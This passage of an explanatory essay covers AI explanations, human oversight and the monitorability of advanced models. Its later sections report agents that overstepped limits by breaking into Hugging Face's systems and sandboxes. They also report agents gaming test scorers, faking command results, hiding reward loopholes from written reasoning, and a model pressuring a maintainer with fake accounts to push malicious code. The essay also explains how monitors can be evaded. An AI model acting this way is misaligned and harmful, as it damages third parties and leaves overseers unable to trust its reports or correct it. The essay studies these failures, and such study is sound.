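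The third kind of evidence comes from training the model again. Developers make many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers they start from, so the same data and procedure can yield many equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. Suppose that 65 out of 100 such models refuse an applicant and 35 approve her. Whichever answer is correct, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her, so the chance that a randomly chosen one is wrong is at least

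min(35%, 65%) = 35%.

This shows that her result depended heavily on which model the lender happened to pick, though not that she should have got the loan. A lender that knew about this dependence would find it hard to refuse her a review.

Freiesleben and colleagues think the GDPR arguably entitles people to all this evidence already. They admit that providing it would cost lenders money and might expose trade secrets, but argue that the right to contest a decision means little without it. If a lender cannot provide enough of this evidence, perhaps it should not automate the decision.

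They acknowledge that their argument addresses only whether the lender judged the applicant correctly by its own standards, not whether those standards are acceptable. A counterfactual can be strong evidence about the standards themselves, for instance if it shows that CK would have passed had CK been a man. The CJEU's suggestion is therefore more useful than their conclusion implies, at least when the explanation happens to expose a forbidden reason.

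### What a limited explanation can still do

Günther and colleagues, who proved such negative results, still consider post-hoc explanations useful for exploring data and finding bugs, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little damage. For example, an explanation might show an engineer that a loan model gives great weight to the application number, which is worth checking even if the weight is not exact.

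*The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* describes a similarly modest use in a hospital. When an intensive care unit is full, its coordinators must decide which patients can move to another ward. A tool now in development predicts, among other things, how much longer each patient will need to stay, and explains its predictions. The coordinators always make the decision. The paper argues that such explanations can support transparency and human oversight, but can't satisfy the AI Act without technical standards, risk management and legal assessment.

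An explanation can also be one step among several in contesting a decision. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) places it early, where it helps a person decide whether a challenge is worth making. For example, the applicant with the namesake can learn from a counterfactual that she would have passed with average debts, and from her file that the lender has her debts wrong. Together these facts make a strong case, but neither is enough alone.

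Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing the exact question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than a general-purpose list of shares. If the applicant wants to know whether paying off €9,000 would be enough, the lender can enter the new figure and see the result. The answer is certainly true of that model on that day, and she doesn't need it to apply to anyone else.

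It would help her more if the lender told her that, as long as her income stays at €30,000, the model approves her at any level of debt up to €5,000. If the lender has checked that whole range, she needn't worry that paying off a little extra will count against her. Ulrike von Luxburg, who worked on the proofs with Günther, suggests something similar in the abstract of *Why informative explanations only exist for simple functions* (2026), a talk she will give at NeurIPS in Paris on 9 December. She wants explanations to come with concrete interpretations that are sure to be valid.

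A range with exceptions may still be worth having. Most applicants would be glad to have a rule that holds for 99% of the people it covers, provided the lender told them about the other 1%. Under the strict definition in the proofs, such a rule is uninformative about a complex model, because it cannot rule out with certainty any pattern of scores for any finite group of those people. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from high probability to future work.

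## Do explanations help people catch a machine's mistakes?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation prevents a wrong decision only if somebody notices the mistake and acts on it. The EU's AI Act calls for systems that people can interpret and overrule, and European guidelines reject token human review. Both rest on the assumption that people will catch and correct mistakes. Researchers have tested this assumption by giving people a machine's advice, with or without an explanation, and checking what they do when the advice is wrong.

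### One bedroom and three bathrooms

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 online workers estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predicted price. The formula used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Nearly all the predicted prices were the same in every group, so differences in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

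The model priced ordinary apartments well in the New York neighbourhood the researchers chose. But it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment had. The researchers therefore invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. Anyone who could see the formula could work out why the price was too high.

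In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although simply accepting its prices would have made them more accurate. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. Similarly, on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with no model estimated the price best, and people who saw a formula did worst.

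The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were much the same. The researchers suspect that participants were so busy taking in the formula that they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

### More agreement without more accuracy

A loan officer is more likely to see an explanation of one output than a whole formula. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations of single outputs in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They had noticed that in earlier experiments reporting benefits from explanations, the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, which involved guessing people's income bracket, participants alone were right 65% of the time, the AI alone 75%, and the two together 73%. When the AI is that much better, an explanation can raise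 people's scores just by making them agree with the AI more often.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school entrance test. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's answer and its confidence, or how likely it estimated that answer was to be right. The rest also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or phrases that supported the answer. For logic questions, it was a short written argument, which is closer to what a chatbot might provide. Participants earned more money for correct answers.

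On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, which is not a significant difference. On the other two tasks, people working with the AI also did better than people or the AI alone, and adding explanations again made no significant difference.

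The overall figures hide a change that matters a great deal to the person being judged. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For an AI that is right 84% of the time,

change in overall accuracy = 0.84 × (change when the AI is right) + 0.16 × (change when it is wrong).

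A gain of one percentage point in the first group of cases would cancel a loss of 5.25 points in the second. An employer who looked only at overall accuracy would then think the explanations were harmless, even though its staff had become worse at correcting the software when it wrongly rejected an applicant.

### Why an explanation can make people check less

People tend to defer to automated systems and scrutinise a case less when using them, which researchers call automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms. A radiologist might miss a tumour because the software raised no alert (an error of omission), or follow the software's wrong advice despite evidence against it (an error of commission). Experts make such errors too. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be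 correct three times as often as they really were.

An explanation can strengthen this bias because it usually gives reasons for only one answer. One of the book reviews that Bansal and colleagues used began with praise but ended with a complaint, and the AI wrongly classed it as positive. If the screen highlights only the praise, a reader may miss the complaint. The explanation is faithful if those words produced the AI's answer, but it still draws attention away from the evidence that the answer is wrong.

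Green cites research in which explanations increased people's trust in a program's recommendations even though the explanations had nothing to do with how the program worked.

Software can also influence people without their noticing. In simulated court decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. This is a reason to be cautious about the trial judge's assurance that Eric Loomis would have received the same sentence without his COMPAS scores, because the judge may have been sincerely mistaken about what influenced him.

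### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They compared groups using a measure that is roughly

g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation.

People working with AI did better than people alone (by 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (by 0.23). Neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence made a significant difference to either result.

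It mattered much more whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One team of researchers had tested both situations with the same design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
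| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's output on it. If so, human review works best on tasks that people already do well, where organisations have the least reason to buy an AI system.

Most of these experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots. In October 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data. The averages were similar. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

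This time, the gain from using AI rather than working alone was larger in experiments where the AI explained its answers. This may reflect a difference between chatbots and older tools. A doctor who reads a chatbot's reasons for a diagnosis may learn some medicine from them, but she learns very little from a few words highlighted by an older tool.

But the finding is weak evidence that explanations help people catch mistakes. It comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. In this part of their analysis, which they describe as exploratory, the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the chance that some would look important by luck. The gain is also measured against people working alone, so it would grow if explanations simply persuaded people to accept more of a good system's advice.

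### Can human oversight make a bad system look safe?

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by software, fourteen stressed human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies rely on, so the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the policies also let the official who chose the system blame the employee who was supposed to check it.

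Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that made the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators deserved criticism, but they had not chosen the system.

Green also finds the Wisconsin Supreme Court's reasoning in Loomis's case circular. The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores as long as they did not determine the sentence. Showing a judge a score is pointless if it may never change the sentence. If it may, the safeguard depends on the judge spotting bad scores, and Green thinks the evidence that judges can do this is poor. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same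 score.

So a high rate of overruling does not show that oversight is working. Yet some official guidance treats a reviewer who agrees too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. Suppose a program decides 95 out of 100 cases correctly, and a reviewer who is anxious not to look like a rubber stamp reverses five at random. On average,

mistakes corrected: 5 × 0.05 = 0.25

correct decisions spoiled: 5 × 0.95 = 4.75

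and the number of correct decisions falls from 95 to 90.5. To know whether a reviewer is any good, the organisation needs to know which decisions she reversed and whether she was right.

Green wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than remove the humans and leave the software in charge. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. This sensible requirement would catch a system as bad as Detroit's before anyone had to rely on an investigator's judgement.

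### Do training, time and authority help?

Defenders of human oversight can reply that these experiments are weak evidence about trained caseworkers. The participants in the apartment and review experiments were online workers with no responsibility for anyone's welfare, and those in the review experiment spent about 17 seconds on each review. In *AutoAnalysis*, such workers benefited less from AI than other participants did. Green himself mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overruled many of their tool's errors. Supervisors there had full discretion over which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate.

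Green accepts that better training and design could improve oversight, but he doubts they can fix it. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to check the system's output. Authority is not enough either, since judges already have it. His most important objection is that organisations adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Checking a prediction can be harder than making one.

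That objection is strong when the reviewer has only the information that the software used, but much weaker when she knows something more. A loan officer with a letter proving that some of the debts belong to someone with the same name as the applicant can correct the mistake without being better than the model at predicting defaults, as long as she has time to read the letter and permission to act on it. This reply therefore works best for reviewers who can gather their own evidence, and poorly for those who see only a score and a list of reasons for it.

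Workplace rules can also push reviewers towards agreement. Allegheny County has required staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This may prevent careless or prejudiced overrides, but it also makes accepting the score less work than overriding it, which matters to a reviewer with a long queue of cases.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

If the reviewer misses a mistake, the person affected may still catch it. The CJEU based CK's right to an explanation partly on her right to contest the decision, so an explanation should help people object when they have good grounds. An experiment by University College Dublin's Smurfit business school and Trinity College Dublin raises the possibility that explanations will hinder them instead.

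ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026, describes a study in which researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. The researchers told one group how the AI worked, told another how it had reached its recommendation, and gave a third no explanation. They measured responses on seven-point scales. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people told how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation.

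Fewer appeals may be good or bad, depending on which ones disappear. Suppose a court makes 1,000 rulings and 100 of them are wrong. These invented figures show two explanations that reduce appeals by the same amount:

| | Wrong rulings appealed | Correct rulings appealed | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| An explanation that reassures everyone equally | 45 | 405 | 450 |
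| An explanation that helps people see whether they have a case | 80 | 370 | 450 |

The reassuring explanation leaves 15 more mistakes unchallenged than no explanation. The other explanation brings 20 more mistakes to an appeal court, yet reduces the total number of appeals by 150.

The Dublin averages cannot show which kind the participants received, but two details suggest reassurance. A general account of how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the particular recommendation, although people could learn little from the general account about whether their own ruling was right. Feeling respected was also the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61 to 72% of the relationship. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, thinks explanations show that the court respects people's need to understand a decision that affects them.

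Respect is valuable in itself, and someone who accepts a correct ruling avoids a costly and hopeless appeal. But an organisation that judges its explanations by how much people trust them, or by how few people complain, will be tempted to choose the most soothing ones. A better measure would be the share of wrong decisions that people get overturned. The study does not show that explanations stop people from appealing, since even the groups that received one scored, on average, above the midpoint of the scale for intending to appeal.

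People who have lost a real case may react differently from people who imagine losing one, but there is little evidence about how they react. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (July 2026) reported finding no study of the effects on people whose own cases in the British justice system had involved AI. Evaluations looked instead at the staff who used the tools, and relied on the staff's own estimates of the time they had saved.

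### When explanations did help

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations helped people catch the AI's mistakes on one of the three tasks. When the AI misjudged a book review, people who saw the words behind its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most people would have avoided most of these mistakes by themselves. Participants also learned after each review whether they had been right, so they could see the AI fail and start to rely on it less. A loan officer seldom gets such feedback on the applicants she rejects.

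The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. This gave people a reason to doubt the AI, and they agreed with it less often in those cases, as intended. But they still had to find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The order in which people see information may matter too. In the third apartment experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they knew a model would be involved. When they saw its predictions and revised their estimates, those who could see the formula were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes. A caseworker could likewise write down a provisional decision before opening the software's recommendation. This takes longer, which is a drawback if the organisation bought the software to save time.

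A fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning helped people correct the inflated prices, and seeing the formula no longer made them significantly worse at it. This evidence is stronger than the third experiment's because the researchers chose at random who saw the warning. They suggest training a second model to detect unusual cases, but reviewers would then rely on its warnings to decide when to be careful.

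Dividing tasks between people and AI may help more than explaining the AI's decisions. In *AutoAnalysis*, people and AI did better when they handled different parts of a task, even compared with the better of the two working alone. In Stefan Buijsman's insurance example, the employee judges the remaining claims without seeing a recommendation from the software, so she cannot defer to it.

Transparency helped the researchers who ran the apartment experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the formula and seen how much it added for a bathroom. They point out that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Like the doctors and computer scientists who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia data, they were experts looking for faults in a whole model, with no cases waiting for a decision.

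## Can people still follow and correct the most capable models?

Nobody can read a large language model the way those researchers read a formula for apartment prices, yet companies now let such models work for hours as agents with access to real computers. When an agent does something its developer does not want, somebody has to notice, find out why and correct it.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In April 2025 he argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people must learn to interpret AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He thought many of the dangers of AI come from being unable to see inside it. For example, training might produce a model that deceives people, and developers can't rule this out by watching how it behaves, because a good deceiver behaves well when watched. He compared questioning such a model to trying to find out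 whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

Amodei hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI that would have a high chance of finding a tendency to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on having it within five to ten years. But he also thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, at least three years before the scan by his own estimates. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

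Anthropic does not seem close to that goal. For METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's safety case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The models' abilities have advanced faster than progress toward the goal. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to doing most of the programming at the big AI companies.

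Amodei finds it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be ignorant of how such systems work, so a critic can fairly ask why he keeps building them. He answers that a company at the front of the field can raise standards for everyone else. He repeated this argument in October in a reply to critics, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This may be true of some standards, but a company that stays at the front also speeds up the race that he says interpretability has to win.

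### What a model writes before it answers

Many language models produce written reasoning before they answer, and this is the easiest part of their working to read because it is in ordinary language. It would explain the answer well if it were faithful, meaning that it described how the model actually reached the answer. But a model might reach an answer in some other way and then write a plausible derivation.

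Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this at Anthropic by planting hints. They gave a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint about the answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. Another said that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was almost certainly the cause, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it:

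disclosure rate = answers where the reasoning mentions the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

The average rate, adjusted for answers that change by chance, was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rates were lower on harder questions. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a loophole that earned full marks for a wrong answer. The models learned to use the loophole more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six versions they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

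These results show that a supervisor can't conclude that a model took no shortcut just because its written reasoning doesn't mention one. However, a model can copy a hint without doing any reasoning, so the models in this experiment didn't need the text to reach their answers. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning, the text has to contain at least some of the real steps. Both models are also old by today's standards.

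*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything in the prompts. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that should have opposite answers, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still not entirely faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a third approach, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, insert mistakes into it or reword it. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't rely on that step.

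A supervisor does not need the text to be a complete record, though. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" in its *Technical primer* (2026) to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Reasoning that leaves out half the steps is still useful if it includes the agent's plan to break into a server. But an accurate text can still omit the only thing the supervisor needed to know.

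The usefulness of written reasoning therefore depends on models needing to write their reasoning down. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Better pretraining is one of the main ways companies make models more capable, so few will give it up to keep models reasoning in writing.

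*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other ways people could lose the ability to follow a model's reasoning. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning reveals a bad plan, the model may learn to carry out the plan without mentioning it. Even a developer who avoids this may accidentally give the grading software access to the reasoning. Some new designs let a model reason in numbers instead of words. Because one network writes both the reasoning and the answer, habits it learns from the grading of its answers can spread to its reasoning. The paper adds another cause to the list, rewarding models for something other than what the developer wants. It agrees with earlier researchers that readable reasoning is a piece of luck that people can't count on keeping.

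Most people outside the companies see little of this text. *Beyond Training* (2026) reported that in May, OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning, while Anthropic's most capable models showed none of it by default. When customers do get a summary, another run of a model has usually written it, so a hospital or bank that has to oversee the system may be reading one model's summary of another model's account of its reasoning.

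*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor actually catches the harm. The monitor is often another language model, which may be too weak to understand what it reads or may even collude with the model it is watching. Kapoor and Narayanan's ordinary safeguards work side by side, so that each can catch what the others miss. A chain works the other way round, because one broken link is enough. If each condition holds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five hold

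0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of the time. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, concluded for AISI on 2 December that many of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Reading the numbers inside

Other researchers look for evidence that does not depend on what a model writes. For each word the model processes, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Amodei recounts that in image models, researchers found some numbers that each stood for one idea, as they had hoped, including a "car detector" that responded to wheels underneath. In language models, the great majority of the numbers were a jumble of unrelated ideas. A model has to represent more concepts than it has numbers, so it stores each concept as a combination of many numbers. Researchers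 call this superposition.

To untangle the combinations, researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder. It has a large dictionary of patterns d₁, d₂ and so on, and tries to rebuild the activations x from a few of them:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here fᵢ is how strongly pattern i is present. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty for every pattern used, with its strength set by λ. The penalty pushes nearly all the fᵢ to zero, and the few patterns that remain often match something a person can recognise. These patterns are called features. Researchers name a feature by looking at which texts activate it, or have another AI model do so, because there are too many features for people to label.

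Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, including one for hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million about 3% of the total. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down and see what changes. When Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

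A list of features does not explain an answer, because it leaves out how they affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these effects in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a stand-in for the model in which features replaced much of the original machinery. For a single prompt, they then calculated roughly

contribution of A to B = activation of A × strength of the connection from A to B

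for each pair of active features, and drew the large contributions as arrows. The result is called an attribution graph.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, a "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature, which combined with "capital" to produce "Austin". To test whether the model had just memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". SHAP and LIME could show only that the word "Dallas" mattered to the answer. The graph shows an intermediate step, Texas, that is not named in the question, and the replacement shows that the model was using it.

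But this example is a very short question with a one-word answer. Lindsey and colleagues said the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Working through one graph can take a person hours. The stand-in model may also reach an answer by a different route from the real model, and the graph doesn't explain how the real model selects which earlier words to attend to. Applying the method to everything an agent does in an afternoon would require a great deal of automation.

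The best results so far are diagnoses of particular faults. Amodei describes an exercise in which one team secretly trained a flaw into a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) reported patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to words for emotions. The pattern for "desperate" grew stronger when the model kept failing at a programming task that it could not complete honestly. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model cheat more, sometimes while its text read as calm. The pattern gives developers a warning sign that may not appear in the model's written reasoning, though it does not show that the model feels anything. These methods are still far from a scan that finds most problems, including those nobody has thought to look for.

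### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents given impossible tasks caused the most serious known incident of the year. On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, intending to keep them isolated from one another. The test's designers had mistakenly included some tasks that nobody could complete. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the incident.

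About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and set up a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Many were looking for a way to trick the program that scored the test. One agent acted as coordinator and gave hundreds of jobs to the others. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 agents were taking part in an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

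Hundreds of agents broke into a real company's computers. OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder, that they did it to steal solutions to the test. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed it would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, and this belief helped drive the break-in. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built that check, so agents that had already worked out the right codes could have submitted them.

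Nobody told the agents to gather credentials or gain access to other computers, but both were useful for passing the test, which is roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted about instrumental goals. The agents did not always try to survive, however. Some deliberately ended their own runs to find out how the scorer would react and left the information for the rest. METR noted that agents which took such risks sometimes believed they were already disqualified, so they may have had little to lose. These agents protected their own or the group's chance of success, and valued staying switched on only as far as it helped with that.

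METR could establish all this because OpenAI let its investigators read about 1,300 transcripts with the original written reasoning. These showed that agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. This is the best argument for keeping reasoning readable, since with only a log of commands, investigators would have known what the agents did but had to guess why. Still, readable reasoning didn't prevent the attack. Wiener worried that people would understand a machine's actions too late, and METR published its findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack.

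The agents also tried to change the evidence. They faked the result of at least one command in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a shorter account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that these fakes were easy to notice and that the team did not see agents successfully alter the master record. Most of this effort targeted the automatic scorer, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring about these agents but less so about the method, because an agent that can fool an automatic reader of transcripts has most of what it needs to fool a human one.

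The investigation was also narrow. It covered only the period up to 13 July, although OpenAI has said that agents had been using such message boards during training since May and that the compromise of its own computers continued after 13 July. It did not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could redact what METR published. METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, but it stands by its conclusions.

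People failed to follow and correct the agents in time to make a difference to Hugging Face. But the agents' runs ended and OpenAI kept control of its systems, so the incident fell well short of the permanent loss of control that Bengio and colleagues define.

### More text than people can read

METR's three investigators could not read 1,300 very long transcripts in the six days they spent at OpenAI. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

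Anthropic ran into the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error gave it real internet access. Anthropic found three of the cases by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth.

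The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, a person would need

9,200,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 153,000 hours,

or about 77 years of full-time work. The search found no other case as serious. Anthropic had no practical alternative to using an AI system for this, but it means that the assurance about Claude rests partly on Claude. I. J. Good's advice problem has arrived in a modest form. One way to check Claude's work would be to hide known incidents in the pile and count how many it finds.

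After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations, according to The Decoder. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already documented dozens of other incidents.

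### Are newer models better behaved, or better at spotting a test?

In another July incident, AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted, and it later replayed the scenario with several models. It reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. This counts against the explanation that the model attacked only because it believed the situation wasn't real.

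Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested but disagree about whether its successors behaved better because their training had improved or because they suspected a test.

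The same doubt applies to the autumn's most impressive figures. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a separate British government test, a pre-release version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

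A simple calculation shows the problem. Imagine a model that suspects a test in 92% of scenarios and behaves perfectly in those. In the other 8%, it is exactly as bad as Mythos 5. It would break the rules in

0.92 × 0% + 0.08 × 39% ≈ 3.1%

of scenarios, the same score as Mythos 5.2. These are invented proportions and there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 works like this. But nobody could tell this model from a thoroughly reformed one by looking at the score.

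The two complaints about AI are now connected, because judging a model by its results requires some knowledge of what is going on inside it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found internal patterns associated with the model suspecting a test, suppressed them, and ran the tests again. In some cases the model then misbehaved more. The method depends on having found all the relevant patterns, which is hard to prove, but it tests the right thing, which is how a model behaves when it doesn't think it is being tested. A company could also compare test results with what monitors find in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to be suspicious.

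Training seems to matter a great deal. In *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a comparison of how often agents cheat, the security company Gray Swan found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain a difference that large. But improvement can be uneven. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that these models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. Such omissions make an agent harder to oversee, even if it never breaks a rule.

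### Low risk, but for what reason?

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's wishes. It bases this conclusion on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly, that they are very unlikely to have a severe, general fault that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from more specific unnoticed faults. One limitation the company lists is that models may suspect they are being tested more often than it believes. None of the eight claims is that researchers have looked inside the models and ruled out a hidden fault, which was the purpose of Amodei's scan.

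In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning models with aims that people do not want. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

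Their review was fairly quick and used no company data beyond Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions. The conclusion matters mostly because of the reason behind it, which is that the model isn't capable enough to do much damage. A model that is safe for this reason becomes less safe with every improvement, and the company's business is selling improved models, so reaching the same conclusion next year would require a different justification.

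### Is AI already speeding up its own development?

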